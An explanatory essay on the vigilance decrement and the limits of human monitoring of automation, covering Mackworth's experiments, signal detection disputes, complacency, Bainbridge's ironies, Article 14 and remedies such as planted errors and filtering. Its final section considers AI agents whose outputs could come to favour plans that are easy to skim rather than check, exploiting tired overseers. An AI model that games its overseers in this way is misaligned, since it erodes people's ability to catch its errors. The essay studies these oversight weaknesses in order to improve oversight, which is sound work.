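# The vigilance decrement and the limits of human oversight of automated systems

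## What the clock test found, and what declines during a long watch

In the psychology of attention, vigilance means keeping attention on a task for a long time to detect rare, unpredictable events. People detect fewer of those events the longer they watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 with an artificial clock. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and describe its explanation as an open problem.

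The finding matters in practice because automation turns machine operators into monitors. Many organisations now assign someone to watch over an AI system as a safeguard. A human is "in the loop" when they must review or approve an output before it takes effect. Human oversight is the wider duty to monitor a system, interpret its output and be able to override or stop it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Critics of these arrangements cite vigilance research to argue that the human provides less protection than it seems. How well the research supports them depends partly on what declines during a long watch, which psychologists have disagreed about since 1963.

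### The radar operators and the clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. Despite extensive training and strong reasons to do well, the operators missed more blips as the watch went on, according to the US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Mackworth was commissioned to study the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). The Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a watch should last.

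Mackworth stripped the job down to a pointer six inches long, moving round a blank white face. It jumped once a second, always by the same distance, except that now and then it made a jump of double length. The subject sat alone and pressed a key on seeing one. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, a popular account, gives about 12 per half-hour. The two figures agree if the signals bunched into part of each half-hour. Either way, at most about one jump in a hundred was a signal. (The rate of 12 every 30 seconds that some web pages give would make it two in five, which is no test of vigilance at all.)

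Over a two-hour watch, subjects did clearly better in the first half-hour than in any later one. According to the National Research Council's chapter, performance dropped by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and declined more slowly afterwards. Broadbent (1958), in *Perception and Communication*, reports that Mackworth found the same pattern with a simulated radar screen and with a listening task, and that RAF records of submarine detections showed a similar early drop. Those records are the main reason to think the effect was not just a product of a dull laboratory room. Later experiments found that the fall came even earlier. Across many tasks, observers usually reached their lower level within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15.

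Mackworth then looked for ways to prevent the decline. When two men took alternate half-hours, performance stayed roughly constant, so the impairment disappeared quickly with rest. In another condition, the subject worked the full two hours but received a telephone call after the first hour asking him to do even better. Detection returned to its starting level, then fell again after another half-hour. When the subject heard over a loudspeaker whether he had caught or missed each signal, performance stayed up for the whole two hours. Mackworth could arrange this only because he knew where the signals were. Benzedrine, a stimulant, also prevented the decline, while dummy tablets had no effect.

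Mackworth told some subjects in advance to be especially alert whenever a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, but their performance declined just as it did in men without the instruction. A telephoned appeal did work, most likely because the call interrupted the monotony. However, subjects received the interruption and the encouragement together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped.

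Shalev concludes from the clock test that sustaining performance over long periods is beyond human capacity. That seems too strong, given the loudspeaker condition. Ten years after the original paper, Broadbent listed several exceptions. Subjects watching for a radar echo declined sharply when it was dim but little when it was bright. Performance improved markedly when the experimenter stayed in the room. When subjects looked for an oversized circle, performance declined as usual if each circle was visible for one second, but not if it was visible for more than two. The decrement is common and often fast, but it depends on the task, so anyone applying it to a particular human monitor has to show that the monitor's task is vulnerable to it.

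### Time, rarity and trust in the machine

Rarity itself also makes signals easy to miss, largely regardless of how long someone has been watching. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their observers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a laboratory stand-in for baggage screening, and could take as long as they liked over each image. When half of the images contained a tool, observers missed about 7% of the tools. When only one in a hundred did, they missed about 30% and tended to stop searching too early. This low-prevalence effect is measured by comparing common targets with rare ones, whereas the vigilance decrement is measured by comparing performance early and late in a watch.

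In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows containing such a disk ranged from 2% to 36%. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) review of the field's first 75 years, people made more reports, both correct and false, when signals were common. They made fewer reports as time went on, and this shift towards caution was greater when signals were rarer. So a person watching for a failure that almost never happens is less likely to report it from the start, and becomes even less likely to as the watch continues. Rest begins to reverse only the decline over time.

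Writers on AI oversight often conflate the vigilance decrement with two other failures of people who work with machines. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight, either by following wrong advice or by failing to act when the machine gives no warning.

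A clerk who supervises software that screens payments for fraud might let its mistakes through for three different reasons. If the clerk catches most of the mistakes at nine o'clock and fewer at eleven, that is a vigilance decrement. If the software has run well for months and the clerk now opens one payment in fifty, when its error rate would justify opening one in ten, that is complacency, which does as much harm in the first minute of the shift as in the last. If the clerk opens a payment, sees something plainly wrong with it and approves it anyway because the software did, that is automation bias. A half-hour's rest might well restore the performance that had slipped by eleven o'clock, but there is no obvious reason for it to change how far the clerk trusts the software.

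### How signal detection theory separates the causes

A falling detection rate alone does not show why detection fell. To find out, psychologists use signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets advanced in 1954. The theory assumes that every event leaves the observer with an impression of some strength. Signals leave stronger impressions on average than other events do, but the strength varies for both, so the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The observer sets a criterion and reports a signal whenever an impression is stronger than that criterion. Reporting a real signal is a hit, and reporting a signal when there was none is a false alarm.

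Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. It expresses how well the observer can tell signals from non-signals, whatever their readiness to report. If the distributions are normal and equally wide, the calculation is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean.

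An imaginary inspector checks 1,000 machine parts every half-hour, 20 of which are cracked. In the first half-hour the inspector finds 17 of the 20, a hit rate of 85%, and wrongly rejects 2.5% of the sound parts, about 24 of them. The z-values of these two rates are 1.04 and −1.96, so d′, the difference between them, is 3.0. In a later half-hour the inspector finds only 14 cracked parts, or 70%. The following could explain the drop.

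The inspector may have become stricter about what to report as a crack. If the criterion moves up by half a standard deviation, hits fall to 70% and false alarms to 0.7%. The cracks are as visible as before, and d′ is still 3.0.

The inspector may instead have become worse at telling cracked parts from sound ones, with d′ dropping to 2.5. The criterion stays where it was relative to the sound parts, so false alarms remain at 2.5%, but the impressions that cracks leave are now closer to the criterion.

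Or the inspector may be having lapses, periods of not attending to the task at all. If 17% of the parts go unexamined, hits fall to 85% of the remaining 83%, a little over 70%, and false alarms fall in the same proportion, to about 2.1%. When d′ is calculated from those figures, it appears to have fallen to about 2.6, although the inspector discriminates as well as ever when looking.

| | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ |
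|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 85% | 2.5% | 3.0 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 70% | 0.7% | 3.0 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 70% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Later, with lapses on 17% of parts | about 70% | 2.1% | about 2.6 |

Lower sensitivity and lapses are very hard to tell apart this way. Among 980 sound parts, the difference is between 24 false alarms and 20, which could easily be chance. The distinction still matters for safety, because an inspector with reduced sensitivity misses mostly faint cracks, while one who has stopped looking misses even a part that is broken in half.

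### The dispute since 1963

Broadbent applied this analysis to vigilance research at a symposium in 1961 and said he strongly suspected that the decrement came from a change in the criterion. He and Margaret Gregory published experiments in 1963 that supported him, although Klein and Feltmate point out that the hit rate in them hadn't declined. In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory used a flash of light every 3.5 seconds, with some flashes slightly brighter than the rest, and asked for a confidence judgement on each. They again found no fall in d′.

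Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite result, also in 1963. Their clock hand moved continuously, and the signal was a brief pause. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on, even in a forced-choice version, where the observer has to pick one of the alternatives offered and readiness to report should make no difference.

Researchers spent much of the next three decades asking which tasks produce which result. Jane Mackworth found in 1965 that sensitivity to brighter flashes fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly and held steady when they came slowly. Raja Parasuraman and Davies developed a taxonomy from observations like this in 1977. In 1979, Parasuraman concluded from the literature that sensitivity fell only when events came fast and the task was what he called successive, meaning that the observer had to compare each event with a standard held in memory. In a simultaneous task,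 everything needed for the judgement is present at once. He tested this claim with sounds arriving 15 or 30 times a minute. In the successive version the signal was a tone slightly louder than the usual tone, and in the simultaneous version it was a tone inside a burst of noise. Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms declined in every condition, as would be expected if people grew more cautious. Sensitivity fell only in the fast successive task.

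See and colleagues then challenged the idea that sensitivity declines only in fast successive tasks. Their 1995 meta-analysis covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of the conditions. The average effect size was 0.73 and the median 0.55, which is moderate to large by the usual conventions. They concluded that observers suffer a genuine loss of discrimination in many other kinds of task too. The meta-analysis was the strongest evidence in the field for about twenty years.

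In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected to the underlying measurements. Most people in vigilance experiments make hardly any false alarms. If the invented inspector had rejected no sound parts in the first half-hour and then began to need stronger evidence before rejecting a part, false alarms could not fall below zero. Only hits would fall, and the formula would show a loss of sensitivity that had not happened. To avoid this problem, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, animals without four legs, as often as targets. The lures drew enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared targets with lures alone, the criterion shifted over time and sensitivity did not fall, but when they pooled all the non-targets, as is usual, the apparent loss of sensitivity returned.

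Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that Thomson's group had neglected decades of research and used an unsuitable task. On the floor effect, they argued that a shortage of false alarms distorts estimates of the criterion as well as of sensitivity, so it is not grounds for rejecting a sensitivity loss. This is correct, but it also means that the studies in the meta-analysis with few false alarms cannot establish a sensitivity loss. Klein and Feltmate also cite a large data set in which the apparent loss showed up only in participants whose false-alarm rate began near zero, as Thomson's account predicts.

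However, Harry Jerison had complained in 1977 that experimenters who induce false alarms to make the theory applicable may remove the features that make the task a vigil. A watch with many near-misses is less monotonous than Mackworth's clock test.

More recent work varies the strength of the signals to separate causes that are hard to tell apart from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. The proportion of events a person reports, plotted against signal strength, forms an S-shaped psychometric curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its ceiling, since someone who is attending should almost never miss an obvious signal.

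McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used the method on 99 young adults and found a stricter response criterion, more lapses and lower sensitivity over time. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and found evidence for the changes in criterion and lapses, but not for the drop in sensitivity. An online experiment, *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (2023), was inconclusive about sensitivity.

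In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tested 356 people on a task designed to encourage sensitivity losses. Pairs of small probes appeared in moving visual noise 40 times a minute, and participants reported any pair whose separation exceeded a set value. Sensitivity should have been especially likely to fall, because the rate was higher than in Parasuraman's fast condition and judging a separation against a remembered value closely resembles a successive task. Participants became stricter and lapsed more often, but the analysis gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reexamined earlier data that had seemed to show such a loss and traced it to a badly specified statistical model.

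Klein and Feltmate, writing before that experiment appeared, thought it unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses entirely, and asked for the old taxonomy to be tested again with methods free of the artefact. The experiment used only one task, so it does not fully meet that request. But stricter criteria and lapses now have good support as general causes of the decrement, and those who defend a loss of sensitivity need to demonstrate it task by task.

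### Why watchers become stricter and stop attending

Signal detection theory describes the decline without explaining it. The best-known explanation has been resource depletion, which holds that watching is hard work that drains a limited mental capacity faster than it refills. The theory predicts steeper declines on more demanding tasks, and its supporters have usually expected sensitivity to fall. Fraulini and colleagues also cite physiological evidence that blood flow in the brain slows over the course of a watch, and slows more in successive tasks than in simultaneous ones. McCarley and colleagues regard their result as a challenge to this theory. It challenges the version that predicts worse discrimination, but some depletion theorists also hold that a drained observer can no longer direct attention to the task efficiently, and they could explain lapses fairly easily.

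Mind-wandering theories predict lapses directly, because they hold that the capacity remains but control over it weakens and attention drifts to other thoughts. Off-task thinking should therefore increase as detection falls. Motivational theories hold that performance declines because people continually compare the value of the task with the value of thinking about something else, so they should perform better over time when the task matters more to them or interests them more. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe recent experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance, which fits either theory.

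An older idea, expectancy, explains better than any of these why people become stricter. Subjects arrive expecting more signals than the experimenter has arranged, discover over the first half-hour that signals are scarce, and report fewer to match. Craig found support for this in 1978 in the results of 30 published studies. If this is right, the shift in criterion is a fairly sensible adjustment to how rare signals are, but it also makes people more likely to miss a signal that matters, such as a submarine.

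Mackworth's results fit some of these theories better than others. Recovery after a half-hour's rest is compatible with nearly all of them. The effect of the telephone call is harder to explain by simple depletion, because a call is not a rest and should not have restored whatever had run out, unless the subject could briefly compensate with extra effort. The effect of the loudspeaker is even harder to explain this way, because it kept performance level for two hours on the same clock without any rest.

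## The case against relying on a human monitor

Critics of human monitoring get from the laboratory findings to real machines in a few steps:

1. Automation leaves people to watch for its failures.
2. People are bad at watching for rare events.
3. As a machine becomes more reliable, its failures become rarer and people catch a smaller share of them.
4. A human monitor is therefore weakest where a rare failure matters most.

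An automated system can become safer overall even as its monitor catches a smaller share of its failures. Suppose a machine fails ten times in a thousand operations and its monitor catches eight of those failures, letting two through. Engineers then improve the machine until it fails once in a thousand, and the monitor, now out of practice, catches only three failures in ten. On average, 0.7 failures per thousand operations now get through, down from two. But nearly all of the safety now comes from the machine, and a manager who assumed that the monitor still caught eight in ten would expect only 0.2 to get through. The case against relying on the monitor concerns this overestimate of the protection the monitor provides, which matters most when someone approved the machine because a person would be watching it.

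### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals with process plants and takes some examples from aircraft cockpits. She wrote that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they may have given little thought to supporting. The main ones are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

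Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator who changes a plant's output brings it smoothly to the new level in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a novice. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. The monitor also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for that. Yet a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, when the operator needs more skill than usual. She added that the monitors of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations would not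 have that experience.

One of Bainbridge's two arguments about monitoring itself came from Mackworth's results. She concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" beyond about half an hour. Automatic alarms would have to do it, and then someone would have to notice when the alarms failed. Her claim of impossibility goes further than Mackworth's evidence, given how well his subjects did in the loudspeaker condition.

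Her other argument applies even to a perfectly alert monitor. Companies install a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is odd to rely on human judgement to tell which decisions are acceptable. The problem is less serious where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a dispatcher can see at a glance that a computer's route runs over a closed bridge.

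Bainbridge wanted to keep people in the control room. She thought their contribution became more crucial as control systems advanced, and that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Endoscopists after three months with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, as part of a trial in which it was on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the centres' records to examine whether doctors became worse at working without it.

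Researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before an AI system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

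This observational study compared two periods at the same centres and had no comparison centres without AI, so it could show that detection fell after the AI arrived but not that the AI caused the fall. Other things also changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. Their diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. The fall was also largest at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high figures tend to drop back towards the average. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use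 of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Another reason for caution is that when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. An earlier randomised trial had found that this device raises detection by about a fifth, so with unchanged skill and similar patients, the doctors should have reached about 34%. Something seems to have held detection down whether the AI was on or off. Doctors may have become less careful in general, but a busier clinic or a different mix of patients would produce the same pattern. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already become worse.

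Even if the AI was the cause, disuse probably wasn't the mechanism. Nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period were done without AI, so the doctors kept practising, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to the system become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would also be worrying, but Bainbridge was writing about people who had almost stopped doing the task, so the study hardly tests her claim. An experiment in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, doesn't test it either. Participants were no worse at a simulated flight task after handing it to a computer, but they did so for only ten minutes at a time, which is too short to expect a skill to fade.

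### Watching a machine while doing other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiments on how people supervise automation. Subjects did three simulated cockpit tasks at once on a computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main ones at a set level, and were responsible for four gauges whose pointers sometimes drifted out of range. An automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected most faults. When it missed one, the subject had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

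The 1992 publication describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults. There were 16 faults in every ten minutes. For some subjects, the computer caught the same number in each ten-minute period, either 14 or 9. For the others, it switched between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone that the computer was not completely reliable.

Subjects who monitored gauges while also operating a joystick and managing fuel caught 82% of the faults the computer missed when its reliability varied, and 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference appeared within about 20 minutes. In another experiment, monitoring the gauges was the subjects' only task, and they caught nearly 100% however reliable the computer was. The faults were therefore easy enough to see. People missed them because they were busy with the other tasks, and those whose computer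 had constant reliability had apparently come to rely on it to watch the gauges. An ordinary vigilance decrement would also have appeared when the gauges were the only task.

Once the gauges were automated, the experimenters told subjects to focus on the other two tasks, so subjects who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. But both groups received this instruction, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

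A bigger problem for the critics is that subjects monitoring a machine of constant reliability did about equally badly whether it caught 9 or 14 of 16 faults. Within that range, performance depended on whether the reliability changed, and its level made no significant difference. So the experiment does not support the claim that people monitor worse as machines get better. Even the better of the two machines missed a fault every five minutes, a far higher failure rate than that of a working autopilot. The low-prevalence effect in visual search is better evidence for the claim.

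The figures also imply that a more reliable computer could let more faults through overall. If subjects whose computer always caught 14 faults in 16 noticed the average 33% of the faults it missed, about 8% of all faults escaped both the computer and the person. The variable computer caught only 72% on average, but its subjects were so much more attentive that only about 5% escaped. Designers can't easily exploit this, because, as Bainbridge had already warned, operators will stop trusting a computer that is deliberately made to fail more often.

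*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested much rarer failures. Each of the 36 students faced one failure in a 30-minute session. One group did all three cockpit tasks, another only monitored the engine gauges, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. Students doing all three cockpit tasks were worse at detecting an automation failure than at detecting an engine malfunction under manual control. This fits the earlier finding that people attend less to what a computer is handling.

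More students also caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, whether they had three tasks or only the simple one. This decline is the vigilance decrement, and competition from other work cannot explain it in the simple-task group, because those students had no other work. With only one failure per session, there is far too little data to tell whether the students had become stricter about what they counted as a failure or had stopped paying attention.

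The students who only monitored the gauges detected the failure equally well whether it came early or late. This result and the near-perfect detection in 1993 count against the claim that people cannot monitor machines. Someone with no other duties and a display that is active enough seems able to monitor well for at least half an hour. But few employers will pay a person to do nothing else, and the more reliable a machine is, the more tempting it becomes to give its monitor other work.

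### Experts, and the quarrel over "complacency"

Although students at a simulator may behave differently from pilots, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, which neither training nor instructions had prevented. They described both as largely problems of attention, with complacency appearing when other tasks compete with the automated one.

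Practice in which the machine fails might do more than "simple practice". In the 1992 experiment, the computer stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes. Subjects used to constant reliability then caught more faults, although they never did as well as the others.

Some safety researchers object to the concept of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. If the only evidence that a pilot was complacent is that the pilot missed the failure, complacency can't explain why the pilot missed it. They also say that no observation could refute such a model, and that people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant for. They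 would rather study what people do than infer states of mind. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports, which defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", shows why they were suspicious.

In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied with a defence of mental workload, trust in automation and situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on. They argued that a large body of experiments supports these concepts, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, and can refute claims about them. This supports the concept of complacency only indirectly, because it was not one of the three they defended.

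Defining complacency by a person's rate of checking resolves much of the objection. An experimenter can then work out the rate that the system's reliability warrants, count the person's checks, and possibly find that the person is not complacent. The 1993 experiments do not meet this standard because they counted missed faults, and someone who checks as often as they should will still miss a few. The dispute has limited bearing on the case against human monitors, which depends on how often people miss failures rather than why they miss them.

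In a broader objection, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Hollnagel and Dekker argue that their field treats the variability of human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of the field's usual remedies would work without that variability. An experiment with scripted faults counts every fault the monitor misses but gives no credit for handling an unanticipated problem. Their argument is a good reason to keep people in a system, but a much weaker reason to rely on them to catch rare failures.

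### From the laboratory to the law

Ben Green applied this research to policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act now does. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine. Others require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

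Green criticises these policies on two grounds. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. Second, by assuming that people can, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm whose errors would otherwise rule it out by promising that an official will catch them. The first criticism rests on experiments, though those described above show that the result depends a good deal on the task and on what else the monitor has to do. The second is a political claim, and a survey of policies can't show how many agencies would have dropped a system without that promise. The claim is still plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

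His alternative is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The vigilance research does not count against this review, because the reviewers are not waiting for a rare event. They can weigh evidence from thousands of cases at their own pace, and even Bainbridge thought that people "working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers". But they cannot stop a particular wrong decision on the day an official makes it, so people would still need a way to appeal.

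A monitor who misses a failure may be blamed for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied the aftermath of several well-known accidents and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the automated system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

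One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. They stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. This was close to the takeover Bainbridge had described in 1983, in which people suddenly need a skill they rarely practise, in abnormal conditions. The pilots did make serious errors, but Elish argues that the blame they received was out of proportion to their control. A few famous accidents cannot show how often this happens. But if a monitor can take the blame for failures, an organisation can benefit from having one who catches very little. It then has little reason to find out how many failures the monitor catches.

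## The case for oversight designed around human limits, and Article 14

Defenders of human oversight can accept the results of nearly every experiment described so far. They argue that each one tested a particular job, and the results changed a great deal when the experimenters changed the job. In the cockpit experiments, people caught nearly every fault when monitoring the gauges was their only task, and feedback prevented the decline on Mackworth's clock. On this view, a monitor who misses most failures probably has a badly designed job, which the employer can redesign.

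Besides catching failures, oversight requires people to contest decisions, correct them and answer for them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), a legal study, gives an example from hiring. The provider of a system that picks candidates for interview sets a fairness threshold under which women's selection rate should be at least 80% of men's. The system then invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer may still judge the selection fair. In discrimination cases, European courts have relied more on context than on fixed statistical limits. An automatic check can therefore flag the ratio, but someone still has to decide whether the selection was unfair and justify that decision to the candidates. Vigilance experiments provide little evidence of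 how well people do this.

*Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, describes two alternatives to a human in the loop, taken from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. A human on the loop monitors an automated process as it runs, and a human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system. The vigilance decrement mainly affects the human on the loop. A manager in command of software that sets pay rises might check every few months whether it treats groups equally, which doesn't require watching it for long periods.

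### Rest, and handing the task back

Scheduled rest has the simplest rationale. Mackworth's men maintained their performance when they alternated half-hours of work and rest, so an employer can prevent much of the decline by rotating staff often. This takes at least two people for each post, and it doesn't address the rarity of failures or misplaced trust in the machine. Frequent changes can also weaken the monitor's grasp of the situation. The manual operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the plant, and someone who takes over every half-hour has to catch up each time. That hardly matters when watching a clock hand, but it could matter a lot when a chemical process is starting to go wrong.

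*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would also keep their skills in use.

An experiment supports something close to this. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) ran three half-hour sessions of a similar cockpit simulation, with a computer watching the gauges. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took over. Control groups left the gauges to the computer throughout.

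All the groups detected few of the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. After the ten minutes of manual control, both experimental groups detected significantly more failures for the remaining 40 minutes or so. Where only the poor performers took manual control, selection may explain part of the gain, because people picked for a bad score tend to do better next time anyway, but it cannot explain the gain in the group where everyone did.

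It is less clear why the measure worked. Handling the gauges may have renewed people's attention to them, or the change may have broken the monotony, as Mackworth's telephone call probably did. The control groups had no other interruption, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right, though an employer may not need to know if the effect lasts.

The bigger limitation is that a person must still be able to do the task. A clerk can screen a batch of payments for fraud without software, but nobody can take over from a system that ranks 100,000 job applications in an hour. A recruiter could still rank fifty of them and compare the results with the system's. If the machine is better than the person, the manual periods also reduce accuracy somewhat, unless the machine keeps running in the background as a check.

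### Planting errors and filtering cases

Airport security services test their screeners with software that inserts the image of a gun or knife into the X-ray picture of an ordinary bag, then displays a message that the threat was not real. Screeners who might never meet a real weapon regularly see apparent ones, so they have less reason to start requiring stronger evidence before reporting a threat. They also get the kind of feedback that sustained the performance of Mackworth's subjects, which is possible because whoever plants an error knows where it is.

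Jeremy Wolfe's group tested a related idea in 2007, after several other attempts to stop people missing rare targets had failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped observers keep a suitable criterion when targets became rare again. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the frequent targets appeared in separate practice periods and were not mixed into the real work.

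Planted errors also let an organisation measure how often its reviewer catches errors. Suppose an AI system makes one serious error in a thousand decisions, and a reviewer checks 5,000 decisions a month. About five of those decisions will be serious errors, and the organisation may never learn about any the reviewer misses. If it plants 50 more and the reviewer catches 35, it can estimate a catch rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. However, errors still make up only about 1% of what the reviewer sees. Observers in Wolfe's 2005 study missed about 30% of targets at that rate, so planting on this scale would be more useful for measuring missed errors than for reducing them.

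The estimate's accuracy also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Organisations can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted ones. Someone also has to stop a planted error from taking effect if the reviewer approves it.

Filtering raises the share of errors in a different way, by sending people only the consequential or doubtful cases. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A reviewer who looks at all of them and misses 30% of the harmful ones, like Wolfe's observers, catches seven. If a filter instead passes on 50 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and the reviewer's miss rate drops to 7%, the figure Wolfe found when half of the images contained a target, the reviewer catches about 7.4 on average. That is about the same result from reviewing a twentieth as many actions.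 If the filter passed on only seven of the harmful actions, the reviewer would catch about 6.5, fewer than by looking at everything.

That comparison overstates how well a reviewer who looks at everything would do, because Wolfe's observers had unlimited time for each image and no one can give that much time to each of 1,000 actions a day. Filtering is probably better in most busy settings. But reviewers never see the harmful actions that the filter fails to pass on, so the organisation also needs to audit a sample of what the filter holds back.

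### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, often for the same person who is supposed to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the current design of agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users have to approve the agent's actions, judge its accuracy and foresee the consequences while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can review them, and repeatedly stops to ask for permission. Many users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will follow its plan. They also get less practice in the skills they need to notice a mistake.

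Tired oversight could also make the agents themselves worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and often evaluate deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove. A tired user may approve anything that sounds fluent and confident. If developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour plans that are easy to skim rather than easy to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed.

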